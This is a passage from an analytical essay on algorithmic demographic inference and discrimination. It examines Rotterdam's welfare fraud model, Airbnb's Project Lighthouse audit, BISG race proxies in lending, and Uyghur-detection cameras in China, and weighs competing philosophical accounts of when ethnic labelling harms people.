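The best-documented case of gender and migration combining in a deployed system is a welfare fraud model that used neither faces nor names. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used it to decide which of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model took in 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, children, neighbourhood and command of Dutch, but not ethnicity. It combined 500 small decision trees into a risk score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to produce bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

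The newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model and most of its training data. To isolate the effect of one trait, its journalists made two copies of the data, one with everyone recorded as a woman and the other with everyone recorded as a man. They scored both copies and compared how many people ranked in the highest-risk tenth. They then did the same with combinations of traits.

| Comparison | How many times as often the model flagged the first group |
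|---|---|
| Poor Dutch, against good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Women, against men | 1.25 |
| Mothers with money problems, against men with the opposite traits | almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers, against single Dutch men | more than 5 |

A check on gender alone would have shown the ratio of 1.25 but not the difference in the last row. The city had written a program to test whether its model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but never used it. According to Lighthouse Reports, that program would have checked one trait at a time and not covered language.

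However, the model doesn't seem to have had a special rule about migrant mothers. Multiplying the penalty for struggling mothers by the penalty for poor Dutch gives more than six, which is above the "more than five" for the two together. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score for people with children and 0.022 for people without, so motherhood didn't increase the gender penalty either. The harm to migrant mothers came from several separate penalties falling on the same people. This is a weaker claim than Crenshaw's, that combined discrimination can exceed the sum of its parts, though the difference matters little to someone whom investigators visit at home.

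Some of the extra suspicion might have been justified if migrant mothers broke the rules more often. Lighthouse could not check this because the city did not release which people in the data had committed fraud. There is little reason to trust the model, which found fraud only 50 percent better than random selection. Its labels also counted honest mistakes as fraud, and some came from investigations that had targeted particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A group that officials investigated more often would have more recorded violations even if its members broke the rules no more often than others.

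Americans suspected male immigrants more, and the police and ICE mostly caught men for deportation. Rotterdam's model instead scored women higher, and mothers higher still, which is closer to the American image of the 1990s, the immigrant mother who lives on benefits. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) traces the model's categories back through the history of Dutch welfare and argues that the city could have spotted the bias before using them. The stereotype that matters probably depends on the institution, with police looking for dangerous men and welfare offices for dependent women.

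The model never inferred anyone's ethnicity, but about 20 of its inputs concerned language, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. The link between the model's flags and ethnicity was loose, however. Turkish speakers and Dutch speakers were both under-represented among the people it flagged, so it did not simply penalise everyone from a migrant background. By contrast, the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud used nationality itself as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*.

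Rotterdam stopped using its model in 2021, when the city's own tests found bias that it could not remove. Van Schie and colleagues date the end of the model to 2023, after Lighthouse published its findings. The city later accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, while noting that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. Deleting those inputs would not have been enough, because the model also used caseworkers' predictions of how long people would take to find a job, and caseworkers tended to predict a longer time for people who had not passed the Dutch requirement. The city changed its list of inputs four times before it stopped using the model.

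## When does assigning an ethnicity protect people?

Rotterdam's welfare data did not include ethnicity, so the journalists who audited the city's model tested for bias by language instead. To find out whether decisions fall harder on one ethnic group, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group. If nobody has asked the people concerned, the auditor has to assign them an ethnicity by selecting signs of it and sorting people by those signs. These are the first two of the Ontario commission's four steps of racialization. A careful auditor does not go on to attribute character traits to the groups, and any action that follows is against the landlord, lender or police force whose decisions differ between them.

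Whether to use perceived or self-identified ethnicity depends on the question. Someone who discriminates acts on the ethnicity they perceive. Suppose a landlord rejects 20 percent of applicants he perceives as Latino and 10 percent of everyone else. Of 100 applicants who identify as Latino, he perceives 27 as White, about the share of Hispanic Americans in Jones and colleagues' survey who said others usually see them as White. He would reject an average of 2.7 of those 27 and 14.6 of the other 73, or 17.3 percent overall. An audit by self-identified ethnicity would find a gap of 7.3 percentage points, while an audit by perceived ethnicity would find the 10-point gap his rule creates. But using perceived ethnicity to count Latinos would miss 27 of every 100 people who identify as Latino.

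| Purpose | Ethnicity to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether hosts, landlords or police officers discriminate | The one the decision-maker perceived | They can act only on what they perceive |
| Counting a community, or establishing who holds treaty rights | Self-identified | Membership does not depend on what strangers think |
| Checking whether a community gets a service, such as vaccination | Self-identified | The people who never turn up have no observer, so the auditor needs a census to compare with |
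| Measuring the effects of segregation | Self-identified, with the address | Bad air reaches residents whatever they look like |

The choice matters most for Latinos, American Indians and people of mixed background, whose two labels often differ.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb has run the best-documented audit of this kind. According to Color Of Change's *COC Partnership Helps Airbnb Formulate Anti-Discrimination Plans* (2023), a 2015 Harvard study found that Airbnb hosts were less likely to rent to guests whose names sounded Black. Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation, pressed the company for an audit and later helped design Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020. Airbnb told American users in a notice on its community forum that they would be included unless they opted out.

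*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Airbnb measured perceived race. An outside contractor looked at each selected user's first name and profile photo and recorded a race. Airbnb required the contractor to use people rather than software because it thought algorithms that infer race from faces needed more scrutiny from its civil rights and privacy partners. Airbnb's own early research had also found BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, too inaccurate for the purpose.

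The procedure keeps the race label apart from the user's account:

1. An Airbnb analyst makes a table with one row per guest, showing how many booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software makes the rows less distinctive until each one is identical to at least four others. If one guest had one rejection and another had two, both rows might show 1.5. It deletes rows too unusual to group.
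3. The software swaps the account number for a random one and sends the contractor that number with the name and photo. It encrypts the file so that Airbnb can no longer open it.
4. The contractor returns the random numbers, each with a perceived race.
5. The software adds the races to the table. If everyone in a group of identical rows has the same race, it changes one of the labels. It then deletes the random numbers, and the finished table disappears after 30 days.

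The last step deliberately makes some labels false because, if all five guests with the same booking record were labelled White in the table, anyone who knew that a guest had that record would learn the guest's label. In most of the team's simulations, fewer than 1 percent of rows were in such groups, so few labels would need changing. The team also estimated that anonymising the data in groups of five would increase the smallest change in the acceptance gap that Airbnb could reliably detect by up to 20 percent. Longer experiments can make up for this.

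Airbnb's first results, reported in a six-year review of its work, came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. Guests perceived as Black completed 91.4 percent of their bookings, against 94.1 percent for guests perceived as White. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) put the 2023 figures at 94.8 and 96.2 percent, narrowing the gap from 2.7 points to 1.4. The relative difference in failure rates narrowed less. Requests from guests perceived as Black failed 46 percent more often than those from guests perceived as White in 2021 (8.6 against 5.9 percent), and 37 percent more often in 2023 (5.2 against 3.8 percent). Both groups' requests succeeded more often in 2023, which shrinks the gap in points even if the relative disadvantage hardly changes.

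The earlier review gives a 2021 success rate of 94.4 percent for Latino guests, slightly above that of White guests, while the 2024 update gives 93.4 percent for the same year and does not mention the change. The update's claim that the disparities between all groups shrank depends on the lower figure. If the higher figure is correct, a small Latino advantage over White guests turned into a small disadvantage.

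A gap by perceived race does not measure how many hosts discriminate. Most bookings go through Instant Book, which requires no host approval. Hosts can restrict it to guests with good reviews, however, and guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews. Airbnb also now hides profile photos from hosts until they accept a booking, which removed about a fifth of the Black-White gap. Hosts deciding on a request therefore see a first name but no photo, while the contractor sees both. The contractor's label may be a better guess at how strangers see the guest than at what the host knew.

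Finding out why hosts refuse people takes an experiment. The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, welcomed the change to photos but asked Airbnb for matched-pair tests of hosts with many properties, in which otherwise similar guests of different races make the same request. Other groups were more positive. The head of the NAACP said that Airbnb had set the blueprint for others, and Evan Feeney of Color Of Change said that too many companies are "too scared" to ask whether their product causes harm. Color Of Change had helped create the project it was praising, but Airbnb still deserves some of the praise because it is unusual for a company to publish an unflattering figure about its own business.

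The design that protects guests' privacy also limits how much the data can help any one guest. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reports that a Georgia woman is suing the company and a property owner, alleging discrimination because she is Black. If Project Lighthouse works as intended, nobody can look up how its raters classified her or connect her to a row in the table, so her case has to rest on other evidence.

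### Surname and address in lending

Airbnb could show photos to raters, but American regulators checking lenders for discrimination had less to work with. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, also generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race, with home mortgages the main exception. Loan files therefore usually lack the information needed to detect discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, used BISG to estimate the missing race and ethnicity data, as *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains.

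The CFPB tested the method on mortgage applications, for which race was on file. It excluded about 12 percent of the original sample, almost all because the surname was not on the census list, which left 190,435 applications.

| Group | Share of applicants on file | Share according to BISG | Correlation between BISG probability and race on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.77 |
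| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 0.70 |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 0.81 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0.83 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| Multiracial | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.05 |

BISG overestimated the number of minority applicants, probably because it uses data on the whole population, while mortgage applicants are more often White. For American Indian and multiracial applicants, the correlations are close to zero, so an audit that relies on BISG can hardly detect discrimination against them.

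These totals are sums of probabilities, but some analysts count a person in a group only if the probability is at least 80 percent. In the CFPB's data, that rule labelled 8,314 people Hispanic, when 11,073 were. It missed about 35 percent of the Hispanic applicants and wrongly included 1,084 people who were not Hispanic.

Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, examined how much such errors distort an audit. They found LinkedIn photos of about 12,000 small business owners who had applied for loans through Lendio, an online marketplace. A classifier, followed by manual checks, sorted the photos into Black and non-Black. Lenders approved non-Black applicants 1.3 percentage points more often than Black applicants when the labels came from BISG, and 2.3 points more often when the labels came from the photos.

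They suggest that lenders may be responding to the regulator's method. A lender who wants to look fair can approve more people whom BISG labels Black, including White people it mislabels because of their surname and address, without approving more Black people. The result is consistent with this, but ordinary errors in BISG's labels would produce nearly the same result. In a separate set of government-backed loans, the correlation between BISG's Black label and borrowers' own answers was 0.52. If BISG's errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, and it labels about the right number of people Black, the measured gap should be roughly the true gap times that correlation. That is 2.3 × 0.52, or 1.2 points, close to the 1.3 measured using BISG.

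Labelling errors can widen a measured gap as well as shrink it. In the invented example below, 1,000 Black and 9,000 White people apply for loans, and a proxy mislabels 500 in each group. If the mistakes are random, both labelled groups become mixtures and look more alike. But BISG tends to mislabel Black people in wealthy areas as White. Suppose the mislabelled Black applicants are the better-off half of their group, and lenders approve 50 percent of them and 30 percent of the other half. Suppose also that the mislabelled White applicants are poor and have a 30 percent approval rate.

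| Labels | Approved among those labelled Black | Approved among those labelled White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 4,500 of 9,000 (50%) | 10 points |
| 500 random errors in each group | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 4,450 of 9,000 (49.4%) | 4.4 points |
| 500 errors in each group that follow wealth | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 4,600 of 9,000 (51.1%) | 21.1 points |

With the same number of errors, the audit reports less than half the true gap in one case and more than twice it in the other. The regulator can't tell which has happened from an accuracy figure alone. *Imputing Race*, which compares several such methods on loan data, also warns that the choice of method can change a study's conclusions.

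Better methods reduce these errors. McCartan and Fisher developed a statistical correction that cut the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. In Dasanaike's test on 1,000 American local officials, Gemini classified 90.4 percent correctly from full name and city, compared with 84.5 percent for BISG and 88.8 percent for a method that combined names with photographs. Regulators might therefore not need photographs.

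It is also unclear whether photographs are the better standard for lenders. An online lender may never see an applicant's face, and may have had little besides a name and address to discriminate on. A car dealer who arranges a loan in person does see the buyer, so photographs are a better standard for dealers. Greenwald and colleagues do not treat any measure as the true one.

They also estimate that if regulators replaced BISG with applicants' actual race, lenders would make more loans to Black borrowers, but the loans would shift towards richer and better-educated areas. BISG's mistakes currently favour people of any race in poorer neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and accurate labels would remove that advantage.

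An audit protects people only if someone acts on its findings. The CFPB has largely stopped acting on gaps of this kind. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since July 21, 2026, under which a lending practice no longer breaks the credit law merely because it harms one group more than others. The agency had already stopped using unequal effects as a standard and now looks for direct evidence of intent, which a statistical proxy cannot supply. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that other bank regulators' fair-lending examination procedures remain. The courts may also read the law differently.

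### Recording both labels

Police in England and Wales record both self-identified and assigned ethnicity. In 1999, the public inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whose killing the police had investigated badly, recommended that records of stops include the person's self-defined ethnic identity. Under the code that governs searches, officers must now record how the person defines their ethnicity and, if it differs, the ethnicity the officer perceived. The list for self-definition follows the census and has several mixed categories. The officers' list, which police also use to describe suspects, has about half a dozen broad types and no mixed ones.

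Each column measures something different, and combining them carelessly can produce errors. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town call themselves Black in the census and 500 call themselves mixed. Police search 30 people from the first group and 15 from the second, a rate of 3 percent for both, and record all 45 as Black. Dividing those 45 by the census figure of 1,000 gives a search rate of 4.5 percent for Black residents, 1.5 times the real rate. Using only self-defined ethnicity can produce an error in the other direction. If 10 of the 30 decline to state their ethnicity, the rate appears to be 2 percent.

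The officer's label works best for comparisons that don't need census figures, such as how often searches find anything. If officers find drugs on a smaller share of the people they searched whom they saw as Black than of others, they may be searching Black people on weaker suspicion. But officers fill in this label themselves, and one who expects an audit has a reason to record a different ethnicity. Airbnb avoided this problem by having outsiders assign the labels.

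American mortgage lenders have a similar conflict of interest. Applicants may decline to give their race, but if they apply in person, the lender must note it "on the basis of visual observation or surname", according to the form quoted in an American Spectator column that objects to the practice. Mortgage data therefore mixes self-reported race with race noted by lenders. Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Details Differences in HMDA Reporting on Race* reports that the race lenders noted matched the predicted probabilities more closely than the race applicants gave themselves, with the largest differences for Hispanic and Black applicants. One likely reason is that loan officers can go by surname, which BISG also uses to predict race.

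The US federal standard on race and ethnicity data prefers self-identification but accepts an observer's judgement where asking people is not practical. The Office of Management and Budget kept this approach from the 1997 version when it revised the standard in March 2024, but replaced separate questions on race and Hispanic origin with a single question that lets people select every group that applies. Self-identification suits a census, which aims to count people as they see themselves, but it does not provide the label needed to audit hosts or police officers.

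The revision also added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. Earlier standards counted them as White, and Mickel points out that this kept auditors from seeing whether a model performs badly for them. The new category will help mainly where people answer for themselves. Observers from other groups often failed to recognise the Middle Eastern characters in *VALID* as Middle Eastern, so an audit that relies on observers' labels could still miss many of the people it was meant to protect.

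Asking is therefore often better than guessing, and for American Indians it may be the only method that works. Greenwald and colleagues describe a March 2023 rule that required small business lenders to collect applicants' own answers. Banks and members of Congress opposed the rule. But some people will not tell a lender their race, perhaps because they fear how the lender will use it, and they may be the ones with most reason to worry. Asking would probably have changed Airbnb's main finding little, since Black Americans' own answers rarely differ from other people's classifications. It could have changed the figures for Latino guests considerably.

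### Predicting race from medical images

Greenwald and colleagues note that health plans without data on patients' race already estimate it from names and addresses to compare the quality of care between groups. Models that predict race from X-rays could in principle do the same for an archive of scans. A hospital might then discover that its pneumonia software misses more disease in Black patients, even if it had never recorded patients' race. The case for this is strongest where records are incomplete and there would otherwise be no check at all.

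The prediction could also make care worse. Radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so someone who reads scans without meeting the patient has little basis for racial discrimination. Printing a predicted race beside the image would provide one. Every later doctor who opened the record would see the prediction too, even if it was wrong or the patient had preferred not to state their race.

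Such an audit could also mislead. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the signal their models were using. If part of it is associated with poor care, such as how advanced a disease is at the first scan, the prediction errors would vary with quality of care, much as BISG's errors vary with wealth, and the measured gap could be too large or too small. The research that found X-ray models missing disease in Black patients used race from hospital records, so it needed no prediction. Hospitals should use patients' own answers when they have them. Otherwise, they could use predictions for group totals but keep them out of individual files.

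### When the audit's labels get out

A table of who is Black, made to find discrimination, would also serve someone who wants to discriminate. Basu and colleagues took this seriously enough to list the ways in which their own system could fail:

- An insider could alter the software to keep the link between the random numbers and the accounts. They thought this unlikely, but it would expose everyone in the data.
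- Someone with access to the labels before the final step could look for groups in which every guest has the same race. They thought this unlikely too, and it would expose few people.
- An employee of the contractor could match profile photos with public pictures and so learn who the people were. They rated this as highly likely, and were working on ways to disguise the faces.

Airbnb's audit system is designed to prevent targeting in bulk, because anyone who wants to target a few users by race can look at their photos. That was a reasonable aim when labelling a million faces meant paying people to look at them. Models have since made bulk labelling cheap, as the labelling of 200 million people in LAION-400M shows, and the CFPB has put its BISG code online, where anyone with a list of names and addresses can use it. Airbnb's precautions still stop its own audit from adding to the danger,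 but they cannot protect users from somebody who copies the photos and runs a classifier on them.

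## Is the harm in the error, the missing consent, the stereotype or the treatment?

Airbnb's contractor and the CFPB, which used a formula, both assigned people to ethnic groups without asking them, and those people were probably better off for it. Chinese police also sort people without asking, using cameras that pick out Uyghurs, and being known as Uyghur in China can lead to detention. Sorting alone therefore doesn't determine whether inference harms someone. On the racialization account, the harm comes from what follows the sorting. On competing accounts, it comes from a wrong label, missing consent, lost privacy, a contemptuous belief, a denied identity, or unequal treatment whatever the cause.

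### The racialization account as an argument

Set out in premises, the account runs as follows:

1. Demographic inference places a person in an ethnic category that they did not choose.
2. Someone attributes a character, an intention or a status to the people in that category.
3. Someone acts on that attribution, and the person ends up worse off.
4. Inference harms a person when all of this happens, and only then.

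If the premises hold, racialization explains when demographic inference harms people.

Most of the account's content is in the words "only then", since it is already obvious that people are harmed when others' actions leave them worse off. Those words rule out harm when nobody attributes anything to the group, and harm when nobody acts, so one clear case of either would refute the account. Anyone using the account also has to name who took each step. Otherwise it is open to Uyan's objection that "racialization" is being used to explain itself.

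### Correct labels and Uyghur detection

Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China. IPVM, an American outlet that researches the surveillance industry, wrote in 2019 that the government had sent at least a million people to "re-education camps". Human Rights Watch's *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) describes the repression since then as crimes against humanity.

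Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, stresses that Uyghur detection, which estimates whether a stranger is Uyghur, is a separate technology from face recognition, which identifies someone by comparing their face with stored photographs. Building a detector takes thousands of labelled Uyghur faces. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, advertised jobs labelling images and video at an armed police camp in Xinjiang, and required applicants to be Han, China's majority ethnicity. Healy could not establish which projects the labels were for. If they were for Uyghur detection, Han workers supplied the labels that taught the model what Uyghurs look like.

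IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (December 2020) describes the best-known evidence, a confidential test report from January 2018 that Huawei had left on its website. Huawei supplied the cameras and servers for the test, and Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company, supplied the software. The software passed a test of its "Uyghur alert", which the report listed as a basic function. Huawei deleted the file and replied that this was only a test with no real-world use. Megvii said that it did not design its products to label ethnic groups. China's foreign ministry called the article slander and said that the country does not use face recognition to target any particular ethnic group, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a function called "Uyghur alert".

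Other documents show that officials wanted to buy such systems. IPVM had already found 12 government projects from 2018 and 2019 that required software to detect Uyghurs, some as far from Xinjiang as Beijing and Fujian. In 2019 Dahua, Hikvision's main rival, described its policing software as giving "real-time Uyghur warnings". Hikvision said in July 2022 that it had stopped fitting cameras with software that identifies ethnic minorities. But The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports a $6 million contract from December 2022, for a county on the island of Hainan, that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection. *China: Hikvision allegedly deploys "ethnic minority" detecting video surveillance technology* (Rollet and Kashga, 2023) reports that in October 2023 a Hikvision guide for software developers still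 listed "are they an ethnic minority" as a function. Hikvision deleted the entry after IPVM asked about it.

The newest evidence covers purchases up to January 2026. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, studied government procurement in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found that police bureaus buy most of the surveillance equipment and are acquiring AI that reads faces and other biometric data. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, list some of the official terms used to search the roughly 346,000 records. One of them, "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", covers every minority, not only Uyghurs. The phrase is evidence of how officials think about the task, but not of how many such alarms are running or how well they work.

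Software meant to detect Uyghurs may work badly. IPVM found a draft government guideline from 2017 that called for only 70 percent accuracy. Suppose that one passer-by in 1,000 is Uyghur, as might be true in a city far from Xinjiang, and that the software correctly classifies 70 percent of Uyghurs and 70 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 passers-by, it would flag 70 of the 100 Uyghurs and 29,970 of the other 99,900 people, so about one alarm in 430 would be correct.

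So most people such a system flagged would be mislabeled, but the severe harm would fall on those labeled correctly. A Han man can clear himself with his identity card, which states his ethnicity, but a Uyghur man can't. A perfect detector would spare the 29,970 people wrongly flagged and expose the 30 Uyghurs whom the less accurate one missed. The error account fails here because greater accuracy would not protect the people who face the severe harm, just as it would not have in wartime Canada.

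The racialization account fits, and the people involved can be identified. Engineers and police chose facial features as signs of ethnicity, and software sorts passers-by according to them. The Communist Party's "Five Poisons" doctrine, as Kondi describes it, classes ethnic and religious minorities as existential threats, and police act on that. The account's weak point is that none of these documents traces a particular detention to the software. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) opens with the story of Vera Zhou, a student who set off an alarm at a shopping centre checkpoint in Xinjiang in 2019 after putting her identity card on a scanner and looking into the camera. She usually claimed to have no card with her and pretended to be a wealthy Han student, but this time she forgot. The checkpoint identified her from her file and might not have done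 so from her face alone, so banning ethnicity detection would not change how it works.

Missing consent explains little of this harm. If a shopping centre admitted only people who agreed to a scan, the Uyghurs among them would still face the police. Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy explains more. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that every setting has norms about which information is appropriate there and who may receive it. A flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, even if the information was never secret. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is Uyghur without breaking any norm, but a camera that turns the same observation into an alert at a police station breaks the norms of a street. Nissenbaum can therefore answer the defence that anyone could have seen that the person was Uyghur. However, her account doesn't explain why some violations do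 more harm than others. Software that alerted the police to left-handed people would break the same norms, but it would do little damage unless the police intended to act against them.

### A wrong label and nothing else

A program might label a woman Black from her photograph when she identifies as Black and White, without applying a stereotype or treating her differently. Psychologists use the terms identity denial and identity invalidation for cases where others reject or overlook the identity a person claims. In *Detecting biracial identity strength*, Meyers, Gaither and colleagues (2022) call it a prominent type of discrimination against mixed-race people. Earlier research found that mixed-race people prefer the company of those who know they are biracial.

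The most direct evidence of distress comes from laboratory experiments in *Psychophysiological stress responses to bicultural and biracial identity denial* (Albuja et al., 2019). Participants heard someone deny either an identity they claimed, such as being American or White, or something unrelated to identity. Those whose identity was denied reported more stress and reasserted their identity more often. Bicultural participants' cortisol, a stress hormone, also took longer to recover. These are short reactions to a single remark. The mismatch that Zajdel and colleagues found among prisoners was associated with slightly worse health, but a survey can't show that the mismatch caused it.

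Meyers and colleagues photographed 33 people who had answered advertisements for Black and White biracial participants, and asked them how important their racial or ethnic group was to their self-image. Online raters could not tell from the photographs who identified strongly. The sample was small, and the first study could reliably detect only a fairly strong correlation (0.46 or more), so a weaker link may exist. Still, if people can't see in a face how much an identity matters to someone, a model given only the photograph probably can't either, and its developer won't know which of its mistakes will hurt people.

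On the racialization account as stated, the woman has suffered no harm, since nobody attributed a character to her or acted on one. If her distress counts as a harm, the account's "only then" is false. A defender could switch to Hochman's definition, under which treating everyone as belonging to a single inherited lineage is already racialization. Her case would then count as racialization, but the defender would have to give up the claim that the stereotype and the treatment cause the harm.

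The error account seems to fit this case, because the right label would remove the distress, but it doesn't explain why this error hurts when most don't, or how one mistake can both help and hurt the same person. If a landlord mistakes a Māori woman for European, she may get the flat and still resent the assumption.

Charles Taylor gives a reason in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). He argues that people form their identities partly in dialogue with others, so others can damage them by mirroring back "a confining or demeaning or contemptible picture of themselves". The label "Black" is confining, though not demeaning, because it accounts for only one of her parents.

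In *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), Nancy Fraser objects to locating the injustice in the victim's psychology, because someone who shrugged off contempt would then have suffered no injustice. For Fraser, misrecognition means that institutions follow patterns of value that keep some people from taking part in social life as equals. On that view, a stranger's wrong guess about the woman is not an injustice, but a dataset or hospital form with no place for mixed people could be one if it shuts them out of something. Taylor seems right that the remark hurts, and Fraser seems right that hurt feelings are a poor measure of which labelling systems most need to change. In the experiments, the denial came from a person. A program's denial could hurt less, because the user knows nobody meant it, or more, if there is no one to correct.

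### A label shown to the person

In 2019, the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford released ImageNet Roulette, an online program that labelled people's selfies. They had trained it on the "person" categories of ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million web pictures that researchers had long used to train and test vision models. ImageNet's makers had taken the category names from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs, and had paid online workers to match pictures to the names. *Excavating AI* (2019) explains that Crawford and Paglen wanted to expose the effects of applying those categories to people.

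Many visitors got harmless or silly labels. Julia Carrie Wong, a journalist at *The Guardian*, got a slur for Asian people, with a definition that marked the term as disparaging. ImageNet's makers then announced they would remove about 600,000 pictures from 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories.

The program matched an Asian face to a word for Asians, so inaccuracy does not explain the harm. A more accurate classifier would have given the slur to more Asian visitors. Missing consent and loss of privacy do not explain it either, because Wong uploaded the picture herself to see the label. Unequal treatment explains part of it, because other visitors received milder labels, but giving everyone a slur for their own ethnicity would have been no better.

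Whether the racialization account covers this case depends on what counts as acting. The word both sorts people and attributes something to them, because contempt is part of its meaning. But the program only displayed the word, and nobody then refused Wong a job or a flat. It seems fair to count displaying it as an act, since an insult is something done to a person, and the same label in an unread log file would have insulted no one. Grok's remark about the surname Steinberg also caused harm because it appeared in public.

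The philosopher Rima Basu (not the Basu of Airbnb's paper) argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong a person even if no one acts on it. In her view, someone who concludes from a diner's race that he will tip badly wrongs him, even if the statistics support the guess, by seeing him as an object to predict, like the weather. Suppose a recruiter reads a model's note that an applicant with a Black name lacks self-discipline, believes it, and hires the applicant anyway because the company is short of staff. Under the racialization account, the applicant has not been harmed, but on Basu's view the recruiter has still wronged them. I think most people in the applicant's place would mind the belief, even though they got the job.

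Basu's account fits ImageNet Roulette badly. WordNet's editors recorded a word, workers were paid to match pictures to it, and the artists were attacking the whole arrangement. Possibly none of them held a low opinion of Wong, and it is doubtful that a classifier has opinions. The account also explains only part of the harm in the Uyghur case. Officials wrong a whole people by regarding them as suspects, but holding them in camps is much worse. Taylor's account has the same limit. A government that calls a minority a poison does show its members a contemptible picture of themselves, but its other offences against them are worse.

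### When an officer does the sorting

In the cases so far, software assigned the category. Police and immigration officers also use software that only identifies people, and the officer decides whose face to scan.

US federal agents sent to Minnesota in early 2026 used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches for it in several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents racially profiled residents and went to places they assumed to be immigrant spaces. Agents do not know a stranger's legal status, so they scan citizens as well. This is a case of racialized illegality, in which agents guess a person's status from their perceived race and then check the guess with the app. A correct match can clear a citizen, but only after an agent has stopped her and scanned her face. Gurmu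 and colleagues draw on a submission by an advocacy group for Black immigrants, and their evidence of profiling is descriptive, with no count of scans by ethnicity.

Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* report on figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law. In 2025, South Wales Police officers used their phones to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten, and compared the pictures with custody photographs and other databases.

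| Ethnic minority share of | Percentage | Out of 271 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | about 7% | 19 |
| People arrested | 11% | 30 |
| People whom officers chose to scan | 24% | 65 |

Relative to population, minority residents were about four times as likely as White residents to be scanned, and relative to arrests they were still about two and a half times as likely. Chance would not explain the difference between 30 scans and 65.

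Not every scan is hostile. More than half were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail, but about one in ten was for a suspected missing person, and roughly once a fortnight officers used the app to identify somebody who had died. After a match, officers made an arrest in 48 percent of cases and took no further action in a third. Breaking these figures down by ethnicity would help to show whether officers scan minority people on weaker grounds. The ethnicity in these records may be the officer's guess, since someone who can't or won't give a name is unlikely to have stated an ethnicity. The recorded ethnicities therefore probably don't fully match the census, though this could hardly produce a fourfold gap.

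The force accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality", and added that scans are few and the technology is in its infancy. When the app launched, Big Brother Watch (2024) said trial data already showed officers scanning ethnic minorities disproportionately. By November 2026, 100 officers in London were trying the same method, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

Tests of the software would not have found this pattern, because a laboratory can measure how often software errs on the faces it receives but not whose faces officers will choose. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reports that the force brought back its live cameras, which scan crowds, after a laboratory concluded that the system could run at settings that create no bias by gender, age or ethnicity.

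Data protection checks can miss the harm too. For the phone scans, Gwent Police's *Policy on law enforcement processing under part 3 Data Protection Act 2018* ticks the box for biometric data but not the one for data revealing ethnic origin. This is accurate because the app outputs a possible identity, not an ethnicity. Peters writes in *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use* that the data protection regulator, the ICO, gave the two Welsh forces a strong report overall. But the ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* explains that auditors only observed the phone scans, as a pilot, and gave feedback on them instead of formal recommendations. Privacy remains a real complaint, since an officer who scans someone unwilling to give a name gets the name anyway. But White people can make the same complaint when officers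 scan them, so it doesn't cover the difference between the groups.

The simplest account of that difference is unequal treatment, which requires only that members of one group fare worse than others in the same position. The 1965 UN convention on racial discrimination comes close to this account, since its definition covers distinctions with a discriminatory "purpose or effect". On this account, the South Wales figures are troubling whatever the officers were thinking. The racialization account also requires that officers suspected people because of their ethnicity. Such suspicion is probably part of the explanation, but heavier patrols in some districts could also contribute. Fraser, whose account fits about as well, gives racial profiling by police as an example of misrecognition.

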